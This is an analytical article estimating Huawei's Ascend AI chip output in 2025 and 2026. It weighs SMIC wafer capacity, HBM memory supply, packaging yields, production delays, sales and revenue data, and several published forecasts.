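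A lack of HBM can't hold back the 950PR, so the memory limit doesn't apply to all of Huawei's Ascend production in 2026, but a shortage of SMIC wafers could still restrict it. Epoch AI's full mix of Ascends for the year would take about 7,600 wafers a month if the 950's dies had the defect density that CSIS's yield implies for the 910B. If SMIC's capacity is 20,000 wafers a month, Nikkei's figure, that would leave slightly too few for Huawei's phones, and worse yields on the N+3 process would increase the shortage. If it is 60,000, SemiAnalysis's figure, Huawei would have wafers to spare.

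Epoch AI assumes that HBM will still limit production in 2027 and 2028, and says its figures are upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short first. The assumption looks reasonable while CXMT's yields stay low. Epoch AI expects CXMT to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028 and give Huawei 65% of them. At CXMT's current yields, that would be enough memory for the chips from about 9,600 SMIC wafers a month, assuming the 950DT's ratio of memory to logic. If CXMT also raised its yield to SK Hynix's 70%, it would be enough for about 27,500 wafers a month. That is a third of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027, so Ascend would again compete with Huawei's phones for wafers.

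## From good dies to shipped chips: packaging losses, delays and sales data

Even with enough good dies and memory, Huawei loses some Ascend chips in packaging and waits months for the rest. These losses and delays reduce the number of chips it can finish in a year. Sales, prices and data centres provide a separate check on that number.

### How packaging wastes good parts

A 910C combines ten main pieces of silicon: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. A packaging firm usually places each piece on an interposer so that thousands of tiny solder bumps meet matching pads, then melts the solder. The firm then fills the gaps with resin, fixes the interposer to a larger base and tests the finished device.

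A bump can miss its pad or crack later. The materials also expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and break connections. A memory stack that passed its own test may fail at full speed beside a hot processor. The packager can rarely remove one bad piece without damaging the others, so Huawei can lose two good dies and eight stacks to a single failure. At the yields reported for SMIC and CXMT, making those parts takes an eighth of a logic wafer and half a memory wafer.

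If each piece has the same independent chance of being joined successfully, a packaging yield of 75% for the 910C means that 97% of attachments succeed. The 910B has only five pieces, so its packaging yield would be about 87%. Estimates that apply 75% to both models therefore probably overstate the 910B's losses. To make the roughly 450,000 910Bs that SemiAnalysis counts in 2024, Huawei would have needed 520,000 good dies instead of 600,000. The difference of 80,000 dies would be enough to make 30,000 working 910Cs.

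Huawei could salvage a failed package by switching off the faulty part and selling it as a weaker chip, but it doesn't seem to have designed the lower-memory version of the Ascend 950DT for that purpose. Epoch AI notes that losing one of the 950DT's four memory stacks would leave 108 GB and three-quarters of the bandwidth, but Huawei lists a 96 GB version at full bandwidth. That version probably has four shorter stacks.

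### What the assumed yields do to output

CSIS puts the packaging yield at 75%, Grunewald at about 70% and Epoch AI at 80%. The table applies these yields, and McGuire's low case of 50%, to the same 1.6 million good dies and 6.4 million memory stacks, which are enough to assemble 800,000 910Cs.

| Packaging yield | Working 910Cs | Good dies lost | HBM stacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (McGuire, low case) | 400,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
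| 70% (Grunewald) | 560,000 | 480,000 | 1.9 million |
| 75% (CSIS) | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 80% (Epoch AI) | 640,000 | 320,000 | 1.3 million |

Raising packaging yield from 70% to 80% increases output by 14%, whereas raising die yield from 20% to 40%, the two disputed figures, doubles it. Packaging yield is therefore a minor source of disagreement unless it is as low as 50%. Nobody has published a measured packaging yield for late 2025 or 2026, when Huawei's packagers had more experience but were also starting on a new chip.

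Packaging losses could matter more for later models, because the extra silicon in each package creates more chances of failure and makes each failure more expensive.

### Packaging capacity

Public sources give no figure for how many Ascends China can package. 3DTested couldn't tell whether SMIC does the work itself or sends it to a specialist such as JCET. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own this step too, but their forecast accounts for packaging yields and not packaging capacity.

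The chip counts allow a rough estimate of the interposer capacity Huawei needed. If HBM stacks are 11 mm square and the interposer is only as large as the parts on it, a 300 mm wafer holds about 17 interposers for the 910C or 42 for the 910B. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips for 2025 would then take about 4,700 interposer wafers a month at a 75% packaging yield, or 3,900 if each 910C uses two smaller interposers. Interposers usually have no transistors, so a factory can make them with older equipment than logic dies require.

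Bernstein is the only major forecaster to name packaging as a probable limit on output in 2025. Two other estimates give this view some support. SemiAnalysis's numbers suggest that Huawei ended the year with more than a million unused logic dies, and Epoch AI's suggest that it had 2.8 million memory stacks left. If both are right, Huawei had the parts for another 350,000 910Cs but didn't assemble them, which a shortage of packaging capacity would explain.

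But the two leftovers come from different models, and either could be wrong. Packaging and module assembly take about two months, according to JP Morgan, so dies that SMIC completed in November or December would not have become finished modules by the end of the year, even with ample packaging capacity. There is no direct evidence that packaging has ever limited Ascend output.

It could still do so later. Patel and colleagues say JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies, so the two companies may have to expand both HBM stacking and chip packaging.

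### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to process an Ascend wafer. Packaging and assembly add two months, for a total of eight. The equivalent total for TSMC is four to five months, since according to 3DTested the wafer takes 90 to 100 days and advanced packaging another 30 to 60. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure excludes packaging.

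SMIC's repeated patterning steps explain only some of the difference, since TSMC's first 7nm processes also worked without EUV machines and were much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the best lithography machines, slower tools or less automation.

If it takes eight months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, the Ascends with SMIC dies completed in 2025 came from wafers started between about May 2024 and April 2025. SMIC's capacity in that period was closer to 20,000 wafers a month than to the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis gives for the end of 2025. An estimate for 2025 that multiplies the year-end figure by twelve therefore counts many wafers that could not have become chips until 2026.

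The next table shows the size of the error, assuming that SMIC started 20,000 wafers a month until March 2025 and then expanded steadily to 45,000 a month in December. It also rests on the assumptions that a quarter of the wafers go to Ascend, each of those wafers yields 16 good dies, and 75% of packages work.

| Wafers counted towards 2025 | Number of wafers | Working 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 a month for the whole year | 540,000 | 810,000 |
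| Started January to December 2025 | 365,000 | 550,000 |
| Started May 2024 to April 2025 | 243,000 | 360,000 |

Using the year-end figure more than doubles the count. Adding up the wafers started in 2025 still gives a result 50% too high. The exact length of the delay matters less, since a delay of five months instead of eight would raise the last row by only a tenth.

The same correction cuts McGuire's generous calculation from 2.4 million 910Cs to 1.1 million, and his harsh one from 270,000 to about 120,000. The Commerce Department's limit of 200,000 looks more reasonable as a count of chips with SMIC dies once the delay is included.

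The time needed to process wafers also makes one of SemiAnalysis's figures harder to believe. To finish 1.2 million good Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2025, SMIC would have had to start the wafers between April and June. At 16 good dies per wafer, that takes 75,000 wafers, nearly all of the 77,000 that SMIC started for all its customers under the assumed capacity growth. SMIC would have needed better yields, faster processing or an earlier expansion. Even then, most of those dies would have reached customers in 2026.

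JP Morgan's own count of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies for 2025 is based on when their wafers entered the factory. If SMIC started those wafers evenly through the year, about 400,000 of the dies went into chips finished in 2026. Dies from wafers started in late 2024 would have made up for some of these in 2025's chip output, but probably not all if production was growing. That makes it more likely that logic dies were scarce in 2025.

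The stockpiled TSMC dies avoided most of the delay because they were already finished and needed only packaging. A total of 800,000 chips for 2025 is therefore still possible. But the fewer dies SMIC finished in time, the more of those chips must have contained TSMC dies.

### Counting the chips sold

According to The Decoder, IDC counted 812,000 accelerators from Huawei in China in 2025, 265,000 from Alibaba's T-Head, and 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million.

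IDC's number for Cambricon can be checked against the company's accounts. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of them were small chips for devices outside data centres. IDC's number is within about 5% of the remaining 110,000, which is reassuring, although IDC may have used Cambricon's own figures.

IDC's figure of 2.2 million Nvidia chips suggests that it counts more than top-end chips. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the chip it had designed for China, in the spring of 2025, before a US ban took effect. At Epoch AI's average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. The 2.2 million probably includes many weaker cards, chips that arrived through unofficial channels, or both. If IDC counts weaker Nvidia cards, it may also count the smaller Ascend chips that Huawei sells for lighter work, in which case Huawei shipped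 fewer than 812,000 910Bs and 910Cs.

IDC gives Huawei 49% of the 1.65 million accelerators it counts from Chinese vendors. The same share of the roughly 900,000 chips in DIGITIMES's narrower category would be about 440,000.

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce gave foreign suppliers 34% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia and AMD have 59% in IDC's figures. If IDC's count of foreign cards is right and TrendForce's share applies to cards, Chinese firms would have shipped about 4.6 million cards, which no supply estimate supports. The two firms must be measuring different things, so TrendForce's percentages can't be used to calculate how many Ascends Huawei shipped.

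These counts make it unlikely that Huawei shipped only 200,000 Ascend chips from all sources in 2025. They can't show whether the true number was closer to 450,000 or 800,000, or how many of the chips were two-die 910Cs.

### Revenue and prices

Revenue is a better guide to the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, because a 910C costs more. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei's AI-chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and would reach about $12 billion in 2026, according to Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*.

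At the start of 2026, a 910C board sold for around 90,000 yuan, or about $13,000, according to TrendForce's summary of a Reuters report. The 910B's price is less clear, but Cambricon's main chip has similar processing power and sold for about $8,500 in 2025. The table uses these two prices to calculate the revenue implied by each estimate for 2025.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910Cs | 910Bs | Implied revenue |
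|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 653,000 | 152,000 | $9.8 billion |
| Epoch AI | 600,000 | 200,000 | $9.5 billion |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | $7.5 billion |
| Bloomberg's sources | 300,000 | 150,000–400,000 | $5.2–7.3 billion |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | none | $5.2 billion |
| Commerce's limit, if all 910Cs | 200,000 | none | $2.6 billion |

*The 910B range for Bloomberg's sources comes from their total of about 1 million dies, with and without packaging losses.*

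Bernstein's even split matches the reported revenue, but the assumed prices are too rough to show which mix is right. A discount of about a quarter for large buyers would reduce the revenue implied by SemiAnalysis's mix to $7.5 billion. Huawei also earns no sales revenue from chips it keeps. Even without the discount, leaving out the roughly 100,000 910Cs it had reserved for its own cloud reduces SemiAnalysis's figure to $8.5 billion.

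The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips doesn't fit the reported revenue if it is a total. Huawei would have had to earn $37,500 per chip, nearly three times the price of a 910C. Some of the revenue may come from servers and networking equipment sold with the chips, but the gap is large.

For 2026, $12 billion divided by Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips is $8,000 each, or about 54,000 yuan. That is a plausible price for the cheapest model, the 950PR, which RTHK (2026) put at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan in March. It is too low for an average that includes 910Cs and 950DTs:

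| Chip | Epoch AI's forecast | Price used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $8,800 | $6.6 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | $13,000 | $5.6 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000–37,000 | $6.4–11.8 billion |
| All | 1.5 million | $12,400–16,000 on average | $18.6–24.0 billion |

*Prices for the first two chips are from early 2026. Those for the 950DT are Epoch AI's assumption and Huawei's reported quote.*

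The first two rows add up to $12.2 billion, almost exactly what Huawei reportedly expects. The simplest explanation is that the projection includes few or no 950DTs, since Huawei planned to release that chip only in the fourth quarter and may not be paid for most of them until 2027. Huawei could also be planning to sell fewer chips than Epoch AI forecasts, or to keep more for itself. The $12 billion projection doesn't rule out an output of 1.5 million chips, but it supports only about 1.2 million sold to outside customers. An output of 300,000 would be much harder to reconcile with the projection, because Huawei would have to bring in an average of $40,000 per chip.

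The projection is based on orders, which Huawei may not be able to fill. TechNode (2025) reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascends in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. At 60,000 yuan each, that would pay for about 670,000 950PRs, or about 90% of the 750,000 that Huawei planned to ship. The Information reported that Alibaba and Tencent were also placing bulk orders. Adding up customers' plans would therefore give a number well above Huawei's output.

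Rising prices show that Ascend chips are scarce, but not how many there are. The price of the 950PR rose by 20% in the weeks before DeepSeek released V4, an AI model that runs on it, but a surge in demand could have caused that at any level of supply. High prices do make it unlikely that Huawei has many unsold chips in 2026. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has said that the company can't make enough even for Chinese customers and exports few, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Its sales in China should therefore be close to its output, apart from the chips it keeps and those in transit to customers.

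### Chips in data centres

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the few places where outsiders can look for large numbers of Ascends. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s by August 2026. Epoch AI identified buildings with working cooling fans from satellite images, estimated the buildings' power from their cooling equipment, and combined this with company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips available.

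The site holds both 910Bs and 910Cs in unknown proportions. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, reaching that total would take about 105,000 910Cs or 230,000 910Bs. Either way, the site has about a ninth of the computing power of all the Ascends Epoch AI counts for 2024 and 2025.

Only one building was operating at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s, or about 25,000 910Cs. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building with servers, so chips can take nearly a year to go from a new SMIC wafer to a working data centre. Some of the Ascends that Huawei shipped in late 2025 may be in the buildings that opened in 2026.

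Known deployments can set only a minimum, and so far it is low. Besides Horinger, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a reported 16,000 Huawei chips at DeepSeek. Together these sites would need at least 120,000 chips, which is compatible with every estimate for 2025, including Commerce's. Most Ascends may be in smaller data centres that nobody has mapped. Others may be idle, giving off no heat for a satellite to detect. According to CSIS, the Chinese magazine Caijing reported that Ascends were the AI chips in China most likely to go underused.

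DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia may provide a larger test. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs there, according to TechNode (2026). At Huawei's quoted price, these would cost about $5.9 billion, half of Huawei's expected AI-chip revenue for 2026, so DeepSeek is probably paying less or receiving most of them after 2026. The schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. If the chips are installed, Huawei must have obtained about 800,000 stacks of advanced memory for them, assuming an 80% packaging yield.

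## Output in 2026: forecasts from 250,000 to 1.5 million chips

The main forecasts of Ascend output in 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.5 million chips. Most of the difference comes from how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each forecast assumes Huawei could get once its foreign stockpile ran low, and whether it counts a new chip that probably uses no HBM.

| Forecast | Published | Chips in 2026 | Models | Basis |
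|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910C | about 2 million Chinese HBM stacks and no foreign ones |
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | about 600,000 | 910C | Huawei's plan, with up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million | half 910C, half 950 | assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million | half 910C, half 950 | double the median |
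| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 910C, 950PR and 950DT | a separate estimate for each source of memory |

Epoch AI notes that its median is close to a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The two figures are not fully independent. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's plan for 750,000 950PRs, reported by Tom's Hardware, so both figures are too high if Huawei was too optimistic.

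Bloomberg's figures of 600,000 910Cs and 1.6 million dies imply that Huawei planned to make between 600,000 and 1 million Ascend chips in total. If a quarter of assembled chips fail, 600,000 working 910Cs use all 1.6 million dies. If the 1.6 million counts only dies in working chips, the 910Cs use 1.2 million, and the other 400,000 would be enough for 200,000 Ascend 950s or 400,000 single-die 910Bs.

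McGuire's cases start from 400,000 and 800,000 chips in 2025 and assume that output grows two and a half times in a year. Even the median case needs 4 million HBM stacks for its 500,000 910Cs, not counting packaging losses, so it is possible only if much of the stockpile of foreign HBM lasted into 2026.

The White House's reported estimate of "a few million" 910Cs is higher than any of these, but it was an estimate of capacity, not output. Making 2 million 910Cs would take 16 million HBM stacks, more than China's entire stockpile, so the estimate makes sense only if it counts the chips that the supply of logic dies would allow. Patel and colleagues similarly expect that Huawei would make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every advanced logic die.

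### Grunewald's simulation

Grunewald's model also starts with millions of dies and ends with far fewer chips. It is a simulation that runs the output formula many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges, to produce a spread of possible outputs.

The first step is to count logic dies. Huawei's AI chips get 37.5% of the advanced wafers, which gives Huawei about 9.4 million good dies from SMIC. At two dies per chip and Grunewald's packaging yield of about 70%, those dies would be enough for 3.3 million working chips.

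Grunewald's median of 7 million Chinese HBM stacks is enough for about 610,000 working 910Cs or about 1.2 million 950DTs. Limited memory supply therefore cuts output by three-fifths to four-fifths from what the dies would allow.

Grunewald mixes two scenarios for HBM supply, and the forecast can depend as much on the weight given to each as on the scenarios themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scenario allows 300,000 chips and the other 1.2 million, and that 70% of the runs use the first. The average is then 570,000, which matches neither scenario, and the median is 300,000. If only 40% of the runs used the first scenario, the median would be 1.2 million.

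Making 9.4 million dies also requires SMIC to have a large capacity for advanced wafers. If SMIC makes 60,000 a month, Huawei's AI chips get 270,000 wafers a year, and each wafer would have to yield 35 good dies. That is a 44% yield for the 910C's die but only 24% for the 950's smaller die, so the total is plausible if most of the wafers go to the 950. If SMIC makes 20,000 a month, each wafer would have to yield 104 good dies, which is far beyond anything reported for SMIC.

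### What makes up Epoch AI's 1.5 million

Epoch AI matches each kind of memory to the chip that can use it. Stockpiled Samsung memory suits the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs faster stacks that hold more data. Chinese HBM and newly smuggled HBM go into the 950DT.

Epoch AI compares these chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Both versions of the 950 use the same logic dies and reach about 1,000 trillion, or 0.51 of an H100. The 910C doesn't support this 8-bit format directly, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The 910C's 800 trillion is 0.81 of the H100's 989 trillion.

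| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.81 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 890,000 |

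Epoch AI's published total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, and a slightly lower speed for the 910C would explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output for the year at 23 million, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Chinese HBM accounts for only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in this forecast. The 910Cs supply about two-fifths, which Huawei can't repeat in 2027 if the stockpile runs out, as Epoch AI expects.

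### Why the lowest and highest forecasts differ

Epoch AI's forecast is higher than Patel and colleagues' almost entirely because it includes chips that the earlier forecast left out. Removing the 950PRs lowers Epoch AI's figure from 1.5 million to 750,000. Also removing the 510,000 chips that depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM lowers it to 240,000, just below Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000.

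Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Chinese memory supply than Patel and colleagues, who expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would need 1.2 million, allowing for packaging losses. The two chip forecasts are similar only because a 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C.

SMIC's capacity doesn't explain the gap either. Epoch AI's mix of chips would take about 3.75 million good dies at its packaging yield of 80%, and some of those could come from the stockpile of TSMC-made dies. Patel and colleagues thought there would be enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, which would take at least 10 million.

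Patel and colleagues wrote that chips with slower memory would not suit the leading language models, either for modern training methods or for running them at large scale. Ten days later, Huawei published a roadmap that included the 950PR. This chip is designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's request before it starts to answer. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement, so slow memory matters less. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at producing the answer and at training.

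Patel and colleagues also said their forecast assumed no smuggling. That assumption didn't hold, because Chinese chipmakers had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the export controls, according to Reuters' sources. The forecast may therefore have been right about how many chips China could make with its own memory, even though Huawei went on to make more with other memory.

### What counts as a chip

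A rise from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million nearly doubles the count, but the average chip is different in 2026, so the next table compares Epoch AI's counts for the two years using other measures.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | +88% |
| Logic dies in those chips | 1.4 million | 3.0 million | +114% |
| Area of logic silicon | 930 m² | 1,430 m² | +53% |
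| H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 880,000 | +66% |
| Chips with HBM | 800,000 | 750,000 | −6% |
| HBM stacks in those chips | 5.6 million | 4.7 million | −16% |

Counting dies exaggerates the growth, because the 950's dies are about 40% smaller than the 910C's. Total computing speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because a 950 is slower than a 910C. The 66% growth figure may be a little high, since the 2025 figure seems to use a lower speed for the 910C than the 2026 figure does. If each 910C counts as 0.81 of an H100 in both years, and each 910B as half that, growth is about 57%.

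The last two rows narrow the gap between the rival forecasts. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if it couldn't smuggle memory. Epoch AI allows for some smuggling and a leftover stockpile, but still expects slightly fewer chips with HBM than in 2025. All the growth in its forecast comes from the 950PR.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory. A 950PR and a 950DT count the same, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. The 910C has twice the bandwidth of the 950PR, so the table of H100-equivalents understates the 910C's value for work that depends on moving data.

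The 950PR may use HBM after all. Huawei calls the chip's memory a kind of HBM, according to Reuters. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, because it is slow and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, the HBM shortage also limits the 950PR, and a forecast of 750,000 is much harder to support.

### What Huawei had delivered by autumn 2026

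The 950PR came out first. Epoch AI says Huawei was mass-producing it in the first quarter of 2026. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that not very many were on the market yet, according to a transcript in *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), from the Chinese chip-industry site 芯智讯, places the interview at Huawei's annual conference on 17 September.

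At an even pace, Huawei would have shipped about 530,000 of its planned 750,000 chips by then. It would be strange to call that modest, since Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends of all models in 2025. Xu may have meant that supply was small compared with demand, or he may have left out chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud. Production may also have grown quickly late in the year. Even so, his remark makes 750,000 look optimistic.

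Xu said that supply rather than demand now limited Ascend sales, and urged suppliers to expand faster. Peddie (2026) called this a candid admission in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. More wafers in September would have added little to the 2026 count, because SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished chips.

An HBM shortage doesn't explain a slow start for the 950PR if the chip doesn't use HBM. On 29 September, reporters asked Huawei executive Richard Yu how the company divided its advanced chips between phones and AI. Yu said China's advanced manufacturing capacity could not keep up with demand, including demand for Ascends, but supply was broadly sufficient for Huawei's phones, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Huawei had evidently not cut phone production to free as many wafers as possible for AI, which Patel and colleagues had thought it might do.

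Yu's answer fits the lower estimates of SMIC's output. The Chinese-made silicon that JP Morgan forecasts for Huawei in 2026 would be enough for about 560,000 working 950s at an 80% packaging yield, roughly half of the 1.07 million that Epoch AI expects. Low yields on SMIC's new N+3 process, or a shortage of ordinary DRAM, could also have limited production of the 950PR.

The 950DT was running later. Huawei had promised it for the fourth quarter. Xu said in September that Huawei was still testing the systems built from it (supernodes) and expected to supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei could still launch the chip on time, but most customers would receive theirs in 2027.

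Another rotating chairman, David Wang, seemed to contradict this at the same conference when he announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Those systems may use the 950PR, or a few customers may have received early 950DTs. Huawei also set launch dates for a cloud service running on the 950, 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, as TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports. Neither announcement includes a number of chips.

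Xu said Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend cards. Filling it with 950DTs would take about 1.3 million HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses, which is slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers in the whole year. Huawei had probably installed only part of the cluster by September, so a count of chips already made shouldn't include all 256,000.

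TechNode reports that Huawei said customers had installed more than 1,000 910C supernodes. If each was the full 384-chip version, they contain at least 384,000 chips, about a third of the 910Cs Epoch AI counts from 2024 to 2026. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang didn't say how many chips a supernode contains or break down the shipments, and any smaller versions would lower the total.

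The summary of 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, applies the same figure of 1,000 systems to the Ascend 950. Even at 1,024 chips per system, the size Huawei showed in July, that would require more than a million chips, which Xu's description of the supply rules out.

The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). A sellout would be expected if Huawei was using up the last of its foreign memory, but strong demand could also have caused it.

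Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect. Nvidia's permitted sales there had collapsed, so Huawei could have overtaken it without being on course to pass the 2.2 million chips that IDC counted for Nvidia in 2025. Huxiu reports that the H200s Nvidia sold under its China licences brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

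The closest thing to an updated count comes from 腾讯科技, which cites unattributed industry information that one Chinese vendor could ship more than a million cards in 2026. It doesn't name the vendor, but the company must be Huawei, since the next-largest Chinese vendor shipped only 265,000 cards in 2025. The million may include smaller cards as well as the 910C and 950.

### Which forecasts look closest

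Huawei's statements in September suggest a total below Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips. If nearly all the 950DTs ship in 2027, that forecast falls to 1.18 million. If Huawei also ships only half to two-thirds of the 950PRs it planned, the total is about 800,000 to 930,000. A reasonable range for 2026 shipments is therefore 800,000 to 1.2 million, which also fits Huawei's expected revenue and the report of a vendor passing a million.

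The total could be lower if Huawei entered 2026 with less foreign memory for 910Cs than Epoch AI assumes.

McGuire's median of 1 million is closest, although it was an assumption and its even split between the 910C and the 950 may be wrong. Bloomberg's 600,000 is probably too high for the 910C, because Huawei would have needed about 6 million HBM stacks. It is probably too low for all Ascends if the 950PR reached several hundred thousand. The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 is too low as a total, but it may be too high for what Chinese HBM alone could support, since CXMT was still struggling with its HBM in mid-2026.

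Epoch AI's breakdown remains the most useful guide to 2026 because it shows which chips depend on which memory. Its total may be more accurate for production than for shipments, since Huawei may finish some 950DTs in December and deliver them in January.
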